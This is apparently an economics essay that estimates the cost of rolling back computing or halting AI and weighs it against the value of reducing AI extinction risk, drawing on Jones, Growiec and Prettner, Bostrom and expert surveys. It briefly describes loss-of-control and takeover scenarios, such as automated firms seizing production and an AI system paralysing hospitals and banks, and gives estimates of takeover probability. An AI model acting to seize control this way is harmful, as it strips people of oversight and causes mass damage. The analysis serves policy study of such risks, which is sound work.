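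Sums of money appear in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They collected 12 published scenarios and estimated the economic damage in each. In one of them, a network of automated companies has taken over much of production, and people have to decide how to stop it physically. In the best case the shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. To price this, Stix and colleagues took the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression, about 15%, and applied it to world GDP in 2025:

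15% × $111.3 trillion = $16.7 trillion

This is the loss in a single year at the bottom of the Depression. If output fell by 5%, 10% and 15% in successive years and then recovered at the same pace, the losses would total 45% of a year's output, or $50 trillion. If output stayed 15% lower for twenty years, which is closer to the "decades" in the scenario, the total would be $334 trillion. Stix and colleagues call their figure extremely conservative for this reason.

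The analogy has a deeper weakness. In the 1930s the factories, railways and skilled workers were still there, but there was too little demand for their products, which governments could revive by lowering interest rates and spending more. After a shutdown, people might have money to spend but no working system for making, delivering or charging for the goods. The 15% comes from a different kind of crisis, so there is no particular reason to expect a shutdown to cause a fall of that size.

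This method is too rough to determine whether a shutdown would be worth its cost. It was good enough for its original purpose of placing the scenarios on a chart, because tripling a cost moves a scenario up by only about three points. The chart uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, with human extinction near the top.

In another scenario, an AI security system paralyses American hospitals, ports and banks until people disconnect them. Stix and colleagues estimate the damage at $13.3 trillion, the average of two figures they get by scaling up hurricane damage to the whole United States. Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual GDP in 2017, gives $25.4 trillion. Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gives $1.28 trillion. The average depends mostly on Maria, because its figure is about 20 times as large as Sandy's. A logarithmic average would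 be $5.7 trillion. Hurricane damage is also largely damage to buildings and power lines, which a shutdown would leave intact.

For a scenario with long blackouts, Stix and colleagues assume that 5–15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. They value each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000–15,000, for a total cost of $2.26 trillion. The Iberian blackout suggests that this price is too high for lost output. Spain was using about 25 gigawatts when its grid failed, so ten hours without power meant up to 250,000 missing megawatt-hours, worth $2.5 billion at $10,000 each. That is more than even CEOE's estimate of the cost. The price may be more reasonable if it also covers discomfort and danger, which GDP leaves out.

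### A cost range for each level

A level 1 rollback would cost almost nothing in present output. At level 2, people would lose chatbots, which were worth about 0.3% of American GDP to their users in 2024, and firms would lose the time that AI saves. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated from a survey in late 2024 that generative AI was saving workers 1.4% of all working hours. Far more people now use it, and for more tasks, so 3% is a reasonable upper estimate.

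Level 3 would add the loss of powerful hardware. Worse weather forecasts would cost 0.03–0.3% of GDP, and losing medical scanners could cost 1.2% if it raised hospital deaths by 5%. The value of gaming, film and engineering design adds another 0.2–0.5%, which is a guess. The total for level 3, including level 2, is about 0.5–5%. The low end assumes that the government exempts scanners.

For level 4, the long-run estimates for hospital records (1.2–3.3%), extra stock (0.4–1.6%), clerks (1.3–2.6%), the further loss of forecasts (0.3–1.2%) and free online services (1–6%) bring the total to about 5–20%. This total counts some losses twice, since a clerk who keeps hospital records also prevents some deaths. But it leaves out most of finance, government, education and factory automation, so the low end is hard to believe.

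A rougher benchmark covers the whole economy. Multpl's *US Real GDP Per Capita* puts American output per person at $71,771 in September 2026, after adjusting for inflation. In 1990, when few people used the internet, it was about $40,200 in the same prices. Going back to that level would mean a fall of

1 − 40,200/71,771 = 44%

or roughly 40%. The benchmark is best confined to rich countries. In China, income per person in 1990 was less than a tenth of its present level, and most of the growth since then came from industrialisation.

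Even for the United States, 40% may be too high, because computing did not cause all of the growth since 1990. Growth accounting gives an idea of its share. If information technology added c percentage points to growth each year, then after 36 years without it, income would be lower by

1 − e^(−36c/100)

According to ITIF (2016), an American technology think tank, the economists David Byrne and Carol Corrado estimated that digital technology added 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2004 and 2014. At that rate, the shortfall would be 40%. But income per person grew by only 1.6% a year over the whole period, which would leave 0.2 points for education, medicine, trade and every other technology. Estimates that rely more on official prices for computers and software are nearer 0.6 points, which gives a shortfall of 19%.

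The contribution also changed over time. Productivity growth rose by 1.04 percentage points a year between the early and late 1990s. A table from the San Francisco Fed attributes 0.45 points of that rise to greater use of information technology and 0.37 to more efficient production of it. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that the contribution remained significant after 2004 but was smaller than between 1995 and 2004. A long-run average of about 1 point and a shortfall of 30% seem fair upper estimates. Without computers, people would have invested in other things, which would have made up some of the difference. A rollback would also leave people with the medicines, materials and crop varieties that computers helped develop.

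The 40% figure could also be too low. Even in 1990, banks, airlines and telephone companies in the United States depended on networked computers. The country also had tens of millions of workers who knew how to do things on paper, and the world had 5.3 billion people to feed, compared with more than 8 billion now. A sudden stop would take away the computers without bringing back those skills or the smaller population, so the first year could be much worse than never having had the technology. The earlier example of an input that is very hard to replace gave a loss of 58%.

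| Level | Lasting cost after people adapt, % of GDP a year | Cost in the first year of a sudden stop, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 2 | 0.3–3 | 0.6–6 |
| 3 | 0.5–5 | 1–10 |
| 4 | 10–40 | 30–60 |

These ranges are judgements based on American evidence. For levels 2 and 3, the first-year figures are double the lasting cost, on the assumption that firms have reorganised their work around tools that would suddenly disappear. For level 4, the low end of the lasting cost is twice the low end of the sector total, to allow for sectors that the total leaves out. The first-year range runs from roughly the loss on a full day without power in Spain to the loss in the worked example.

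A 40% loss is therefore near the top of the range for a gradual level 4 rollback and below the middle of the range for a sudden one. It would cost the United States about $12 trillion a year. The same percentage loss worldwide would be about $45 trillion a year, nearly three times the figure that Stix and colleagues took from the Great Depression.

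## What avoiding an AI catastrophe is worth

A rollback that cost 40% of GDP could be worthwhile if it prevented a bad enough disaster. Weighing the cost against the benefit requires putting a monetary value on a small reduction in the chance that everyone dies. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air.

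### From one life to a whole population

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to AI. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, then sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000, but it would protect the rest of a person's life and could be paid gradually. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP per person. The calculation leaves out future generations and counts only what people now alive would pay for their own safety.

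The $10 million is an American figure. If people everywhere value their lives in the same proportion to income, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of GDP in each country, or $130 trillion worldwide.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the fall in economic activity cost Americans nearly 4% of GDP. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones accepts that the analogy is limited, since nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. Covid also killed mainly old people, who had fewer years left to live.

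### How much to spend

Even if people would pay $100,000 to remove a risk, spending that much might not remove it. Jones therefore models a choice between consumption and spending on safety. Let c be consumption, x spending on safety, δ(x) the risk that remains, and V the value of life once the danger has passed. People divide their income between c and x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

where u(c) is the well-being they get from consumption. At the best choice, the last dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it could have bought. Jones rearranges this condition into

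s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones uses 0.01 as a low estimate. The value of life is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year, or about 180. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

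In the fuller model, the effectiveness of further spending depends on how much people have already spent. The baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The table gives results from the March 2025 version of the paper.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
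| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or very hard to reduce. In the baseline, that happens if the starting risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is five times less effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with starting risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. Across these simulations, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of them.

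These amounts look too high by Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, the average American gives up 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years, or about $88,000, to reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000. The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as a single year's sacrifice. With this corrected, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. The 15.8% answer is then right for a starting risk of 10%, and the 8.3% answer for a starting risk of 5%. With the same correction, the short formula gives 0.18% of GDP at a 1% risk and 1.8% at a 10% risk, for ten years of spending.

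The abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. That seems right for risks of several percent but doubtful for a risk of 1%. However, the model may underestimate what small budgets can achieve. In the baseline, spending 0.1% of American GDP for one year, about $30 billion, removes less than a thousandth of the removable risk. The first $30 billion would probably remove more, because people can start with the cheapest and most promising measures.

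Jones has since suggested a smaller sum. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion a year, "easy to justify". Over ten years this would cost each American about $2,900, so the spending would have to reduce the risk by only 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Whether to build it at all

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider the option of not developing it. In their model, a planner who wants the best for humanity chooses whether to allow transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it goes well, consumption grows by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without it. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. In their baseline, the planner allows transformative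 AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

This threshold depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called relative risk aversion, θ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^θ, so it halves if θ = 1 and falls to a quarter if θ = 2. The baseline uses θ = 1.5, for which the well-being from consumption C is

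u(C) = 2 × (1 − 1/√C)

Consumption, C, is measured in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Well-being, u, never exceeds 2, however rich people become. The published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which gives u = 1.99. They already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so no amount of growth could justify risking more than about 0.5% of it.

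For someone who spends $47,000 a year, this would put the minimum at one dollar a year and make a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. The usual $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, is $250,000 a year, or only about 4.5 times the average American's consumption. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the minimum to match this value, with everything else unchanged.

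| θ | Largest acceptable risk, as published | With a year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Discounting later years of life would lower the last column, to about 13% for θ = 1.5. Even so, the threshold of 0.28% is a poor guide to how much risk ordinary safety policy would allow. The general pattern, that extra wealth justifies less risk the faster it loses its value, is more reliable.

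Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make transformative AI safe. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. With growth of 30% and their usual discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 25%. These results use θ = 1, which they consider cautious because the planner would give up more if θ were higher.

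The payments are so large partly because extinction would destroy a much richer future. After 50 years of 30% growth, people would consume about 3 million times as much as they do now. Jones doubts that growth would speed up so abruptly. In his 2026 slides, he argues that production depends on its weakest links, so the tasks machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and he calculates that unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. The accompanying working paper warns that weak links could also speed up the harm, for instance if someone used AI to hack the financial system. Slower growth would make the risk less worth taking. If transformative AI raised growth to only 5%, the largest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's baseline would fall from 0.28% to 0.11%.

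### The case for accepting some risk

An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how long people should go on using a technology that makes them richer but could kill them all. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that people can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk

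The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion* of Jones's work (2025) puts the left-hand side at about 6 today. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. If θ = 1, it reaches 10 after 40 years, by which time the total risk is 33%. If θ = 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

This result changes if AI also lengthens lives. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's well-being, but an extra decade of good health is worth about as much as the decade before it. Jones therefore finds that even people who care little about extra consumption could reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also cured diseases.

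The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their annual risk of death would be about 0.07% and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone, p, satisfied

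(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97%.

That figure depends on people valuing the year 3000 as much as next year. The table shows the largest acceptable risk with and without a 3% discount rate, assuming a constant yearly chance of death.

| Expected years of life after AI | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |

The comparison is also with never building superintelligence, but most supporters of a halt want to build it later and more safely. Bostrom models this choice too, and finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It can be longer if the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow, but not so slow that waiting does little to reduce the risk.

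About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence would save nearly all of them, a year's delay is good for people now alive only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. By the same rough calculation, a 20-year halt would have to reduce the risk by around 15 points. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life should require a much smaller reduction.

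Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations to later work. A critic discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong objects that existing people want not only extra years for themselves but also happy lives for their children, and that many would hate the world to end even after their own deaths. An 80-year-old parent might therefore vote against an early AI launch even if they stood to gain the most from it.

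### How likely is a catastrophe?

Whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% matters more than most details of these models. In the largest survey of experts, published in 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The averages were above 10% because some researchers gave very high numbers.

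Other estimates differ enormously. Growiec and Prettner take most of the individual estimates below from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

| Source | Probability of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Under 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction | 0.38% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | About 3% by 2100 |
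| AI researchers in the 2024 survey | 5–10% (median) |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | About 10% by 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, advocate of a halt | Over 95% |

These people were not all answering the same question. Only some gave a date, and some included outcomes in which humans survive but lose control. Lashkari points out that the $10 million value of a life does not directly apply to such outcomes.

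Part of the disagreement is easy to explain, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. Growiec and Prettner write its probability as

p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

where p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 the chance that it takes over important decisions, p3 the chance that its goals then conflict with human welfare, and p4 the chance that goals which were good at first later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If all four are 30%, the total is 5%. If all four are 70%, it is 45%. Two people who disagree moderately at each step can therefore be far apart at the end.

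The survey has several weaknesses. People are bad at judging small probabilities, and the wording affects their answers. The higher median of 10% came from a question about one cause, the failure to control advanced AI, although one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Lashkari quotes critics who object that organisations concerned about extinction funded and phrased the survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that it asked how much to worry instead of analysing particular risks. The low estimates have problems too, since Metaculus users have little reason to predict extinction when nobody would be left to reward them.

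The survey also dates from 2023, when the researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. By April 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for transformative AI was 2032. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which is a reason to raise the survey's estimates of the risk, although researchers have also learned more about how AI systems behave.

The 5–10% range seems a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured the probability, and no experiment could measure it directly. A cost-benefit calculation still shows how large the risk would have to be for a given policy to make sense. Some critics consider the calculation pointless without a measured probability, but a government that refuses to choose a number still has to choose a policy, and doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is small or hard to reduce.

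For cases where nobody knows the odds, Lashkari suggests instead choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. This favours strict limits on AI if one plausible probability of extinction is 95%. But the same caution applies to a rollback, which at worst would impoverish the world without reducing the risk. A policy that governments can reverse as they learn more has an advantage against both dangers, and lifting a cap on AI training is easier than rebuilding a dismantled computer industry.

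The policy's effect on the risk is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. A treaty that leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe at 10% isn't worth spending anything on. Jones's figures for effectiveness are assumptions, and neither the survey nor the individual estimates cover how much any particular limit would help.

### Do values from small risks apply to extinction?

The $10 million figure comes from choices about tiny risks. For example, workers might want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a 10% risk, and most couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death.

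Jones's assumptions allow a rough correction. Suppose that θ = 2 and a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption. To avoid an immediate risk of death, people would then give up the following share of their consumption for the rest of their lives:

| Risk avoided | By simple multiplication | After allowing for falling consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 45% | 31% |
| 50% | 225% | 69% |

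Simple multiplication works well for a 1% risk, overstates the value of avoiding a 10% risk by almost half, and gives an impossible answer at 50%. The corrected amounts are still large, so this objection weakens the case for extreme spending more than the case for large spending.

Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. If each of 8 billion people faced an independent 1% risk, about 80 million would die and the survivors would continue their families and their work. A 1% risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but if it happened, nobody would be left. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may sensibly accept more risk to their own lives than to humanity, because their children and relatives can outlive them. On this view, $10 million per person is too low a price for preventing extinction.

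### What if a policy only delays the danger?

A halt might only postpone a catastrophe, but the delay would still be worth something. An American with 40 years left to live would value removing a 10% risk of death at about $1 million. Delaying the same risk by ten years would give that person a 10% chance of gaining ten years of life. At $250,000 per year of life, the delay is worth 10% × 10 × $250,000 = $250,000, a quarter as much as removing the risk.

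Delay is worth more if people use the time to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger. The first builds up every month that a powerful model is in use, because the model has repeated chances to cause harm. The second comes with each advance in ability, however slowly developers make it. Slowing research therefore adds to the first and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety research improves in the meantime.

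In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if nobody intervenes. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had in that period, but the policy doesn't delay any new AI abilities. Gan describes the probabilities as judgements about risk, not estimates, so the size of these reductions is uncertain. But they suggest that halting training without doing more safety research could waste much of the time gained.

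A rollback might waste that time too, because researchers need computers and existing AI models to study how such systems fail. Removing the computers would make a dangerous model harder to build, but it would also hinder research into how to build a safe one.

### Other risks from a poorer world

A poorer society has less to spend on medicine, clean water and safe roads. Broughel and Viscusi estimated in 2021 that every $109 million of lost income leads to about one extra death in the United States. At that rate, an annual loss of $12 trillion, the top of the range for a gradual level 4 rollback, would cause about 110,000 extra deaths a year. Valued at $10 million each, these deaths would raise the annual cost by $1.1 trillion, or about a tenth. The estimate is based on much smaller losses, so a 40% fall in income could kill more people than this rate implies, especially if it led to war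 or famine.

Giving up technology could also leave humanity less able to survive other disasters. Laboratories use computers to identify new viruses and design vaccines, and Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter biological weapons. Growiec and Prettner reply that these dangers are small compared with AI. They think humanity could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons cut this to a tenth or a hundredth. If the starting figure is 300,000 years, the resulting risk is about 0.3–3% per century. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% per century from everything except AI.

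If the risk from AI is 10% or more, it is probably larger than all the other risks combined. If it is closer to 1%, a policy that removed it could easily do more harm than good by making a pandemic or a nuclear war harder to survive. AI could also make these disasters more likely, for instance by helping someone design a virus, so limiting AI might reduce several risks at once. A cap on AI training would let vaccine researchers keep their computers, while a level 4 rollback would take many of them away.

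### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would prevent all future generations from being born. Some philosophers think this harms nobody, since people who never exist cannot miss anything. Others, including Ord, think it would be by far the greatest loss, because trillions of people might otherwise live.

Jones tests a modest version of the second view by adding one future generation as large as the present population. Each newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average living American, so the value at stake triples. The best level of spending in his baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. After the correction for ten years of spending, it rises from zero to about 2.7%, so whether to spend anything on a 1% risk can depend on even limited concern for descendants. With ten future generations, the value at stake would be 21 times the original, and removing a 1% risk of extinction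 would be worth about 25 years of GDP.

If all possible future people counted equally, almost any reduction in the risk would outweigh almost any cost. Few governments reason this way, since they give little weight to people in other countries, let alone to people in the distant future. Jones avoids the dispute over how much future people count by considering only what existing people would pay to protect their own lives. Those lives alone justify considerable spending if the risk is several percent and governments can reduce it.

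Concern for the distant future is also a reason to avoid a permanent rollback. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which people survive but can never recover their potential. A world that gave up computers forever might qualify, since it could lose most of the knowledge and prosperity that later generations would have built. A 50-year rollback would be terrible for those who lived through it, but if it prevented extinction, their descendants could still build most of that knowledge and prosperity.

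## Comparing a rollback with narrower limits

A 20-year rollback that cost 40% of GDP would have to lower the risk of extinction by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points to be worth its cost. Nobody can measure how much it would actually lower that risk. Many AI researchers put the whole risk at 5–10%, so such a rollback could be better than doing nothing. It would still be a poor choice if a cap on AI training removed most of the same risk at a small fraction of the cost.

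### The break-even reduction in risk

A policy breaks even when the safety it buys is worth exactly what people give up for it:

break-even risk reduction = cost in years of consumption ÷ value of remaining life in years of consumption

Jones values the average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Suppose that a level 4 rollback lasts 20 years and that consumption falls by 40%, in line with GDP. Each person then loses 40% × 20 = 8 years of consumption, so the rollback breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of dying from AI by 8/180, or about 4.4 percentage points. A policy that lowers consumption by 2% for 20 years takes away 0.4 years' worth, so it breaks even at 0.4/180, or about 0.2 points.

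This calculation treats every lost dollar alike, although people who are losing 40% of their income give up luxuries first and necessities later. Jones's model allows for this by measuring well-being as a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption and its present level is 1:

- well-being from consumption now: −1/1 = −1
- well-being during the rollback: −1/0.6 = −1.67
- loss over 20 years: 0.67 × 20 = 13.3 years of present consumption
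- break-even reduction: 13.3/180 = 7.4 percentage points

For a 2% loss the correction makes almost no difference, because people give up only things they value little.

| Fall in consumption for 20 years | Break-even if every dollar counts equally | Break-even if each lost dollar hurts more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 7.4 |
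| 60% | 6.7 | 16.7 |

These thresholds are favourable to the rollback, partly because they assume that the catastrophe would otherwise happen soon. If it were ten years away, an American with 40 years left to live would lose only 30, and the thresholds for a 40% loss would rise by a third, to 5.9 and 9.9 points. Counting lost investment and public services as well as consumption would also raise them. A 40% fall in GDP per person comes to $680,000 over 20 years, which is worth 6.8 points even if every dollar counts equally.

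The 40% figure is based on output per person, so it leaves out deaths from worse healthcare. If returning to paper records raised hospital deaths by 5%, about 35,000 more Americans would die each year. Over 20 years that is 700,000 people, or 0.2% of the population, so the rollback would have to reduce risk by another 0.2 percentage points to offset those deaths. At the upper bound of 245,000 deaths a year, the additional reduction would have to be 1.4 points instead of 0.2. The 110,000 deaths a year that might result from lower incomes would add about 0.6 points.

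Adding the lower hospital figure and the deaths from poverty raises the threshold from 4.4 to just over 5 points, or from 7.4 to just over 8. The true increase is probably smaller, because many of the people who died would be old or ill and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of an extinction.

### Why neighbouring levels matter

Suppose that the risk of extinction from AI is 10%. Narrow limits on AI would cost 2% of consumption a year and reduce the risk by 8 percentage points, while a rollback would cost 40% and reduce it by 9. A rollback would be better than doing nothing, since 9 points is more than the 8 needed to justify its costs, including deaths. But a government that can choose narrow limits would get 8 of those points anyway, so the rollback would cost an extra 38% of consumption a year to reduce the risk by only one more point.

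If every dollar counts equally, a rollback costs 7.6 more years of consumption than narrower limits, or about $426,000 per person, and the extra safety is worth $100,000. To justify that cost, the rollback would have to remove 4.2 more points of risk than narrower limits would, or 7.2 if each additional dollar lost does more harm than the last. The extra safety is therefore too small by a factor of between four and seven, before counting any deaths.

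The rollback would roughly break even if it cost 10% of GDP, the low end of the level 4 range. It would then cost 8% of GDP more than the narrow limits, while one point is worth 1.8 years of consumption, or 9% a year for 20 years. That low end already assumes a gradual withdrawal and successful adaptation.

The same method gives a threshold for each step up the scale. The table uses the ranges for lasting costs and accounts for each lost dollar doing more harm.

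| Step | Extra cost, % of GDP a year | Extra risk the step must remove |
|---|---|---|
| From level 1 to level 2 | 0.3–3 | 0.03–0.3 points |
| From level 2 to level 3 | 0.2–2 | 0.02–0.2 points |
| From level 3 to level 4 | 9.5–35 | 1.2–6.8 points |

Even a small gain in safety could justify withdrawing AI services or powerful graphics cards. The largest increase in cost comes at level 4, where the rules reach the computers that run hospitals, ports and banks. These figures understate the cost of level 3 because they leave out inspections of private homes.

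How much risk each step would remove is a matter of opinion. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent one, and at 7% under an international deal that slows development for about ten years. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a similar deal between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that he still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under that plan.

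On these estimates, the first strict limits remove far more risk than a rollback could remove after them. To barely justify a rollback, it would have to remove all of Greenblatt's remaining 7 points, or about half of Kokotajlo's 15. Part of the remaining risk comes from the last step of the AI Futures Project's plan, in which people build superintelligence. A rollback could postpone that step, but it would also take away the computers that researchers need to make it safer.

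### When a rollback would pass

A rollback looks better if narrow limits fail. If they removed only 1 point of a 10% risk and the rollback still removed 9, its extra 8 points would be worth slightly more than the 7.2 it needs, though deaths from worse healthcare and lower incomes would use up the difference. A government that had to choose now, without knowing whether narrow limits would work, would need to think the chance of complete failure was at least 78%. The calculation is

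9f + 1 × (1 − f) ≥ 7.2

where f is the chance that narrow limits remove nothing. If every dollar counted equally, the necessary chance would be 40%.

Governments can start with the narrow limits and see whether they work. That is the better plan unless the limits would fail without warning. If level 1 failed because better algorithms let people train dangerous models on gaming computers, the next option would be level 3, at an extra cost of perhaps 2% of GDP. Level 4 would be worth considering only if dangerous AI could spread through ordinary machines that governments had no other way to control.

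A very high risk could also justify going beyond narrow limits to a rollback. If narrow limits remove 80% of the total risk, whatever its size, and a rollback removes another 10%, the total risk must be at least 72% for the rollback to provide the required further reduction of 7.2 percentage points. If every dollar counts equally, the threshold falls to 42%. Hinton's estimate of 50% exceeds only the lower threshold. Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95% exceeds both, but he argues for a narrow ban because he thinks one could work.

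Counting future generations changes the result more easily. In Jones's calculation, each future generation as large as the present one adds twice the value of everyone now alive to the loss from extinction. Three such generations make extinction seven times as bad, which lowers the threshold from 7.2 points to about 1. Someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones could therefore accept the rollback for its one extra point of risk reduction.

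However, those generations also lose everything if another disaster ends humanity. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 1.4% over 20 years from causes other than AI. If a poorer world with fewer laboratories and slower communications made those disasters 70% more likely, the rollback would add about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel its advantage. Giving more weight to the future would not favor the rollback, because the added risk and the avoided risk would both matter more.

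If the danger returned in full when the rollback ended, a person with 40 years left to live would gain only half as much as if the danger had been prevented. The rollback would therefore have to delay twice as much risk to break even.

### What stopping AI alone would cost

The 2% cost of narrow limits is an assumption, and critics expect a halt to cost much more. One cost is the equipment that companies have already bought. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle invested over $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. If a ban made all of that investment worthless, the loss would be more than $1.2 trillion, or about 4% of a year's American GDP.

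In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (September 2026), the economist Justin Wolfers addresses whether the United States could afford to lose its bet on AI. He argues that the investment at stake amounts to "only a year or two of GDP growth". At 2% growth, two years would add about $1.2 trillion to American GDP, the same as the five companies' spending. Wolfers thinks the possible gains and harms from advanced AI run to quadrillions of dollars, so a loss of trillions has "too few zeros" to decide the matter.

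Jones values a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3.4 quadrillion. At that value, losing $1.2 trillion would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by as little as 0.04 percentage points.

Even that overstates what a narrow ban would waste. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models, so many of the chips would stay in use. The building and its power supply account for about a third of the cost of a data centre campus, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and some of this infrastructure could serve other purposes.

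A ban would also stop future projects, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects to bring total investment to $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. But companies could put the money they have not yet spent to other uses. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of American GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year. Some of the workers and capital that now go into data centres could return to such projects, so the loss is how much more AI would have earned than these alternatives.

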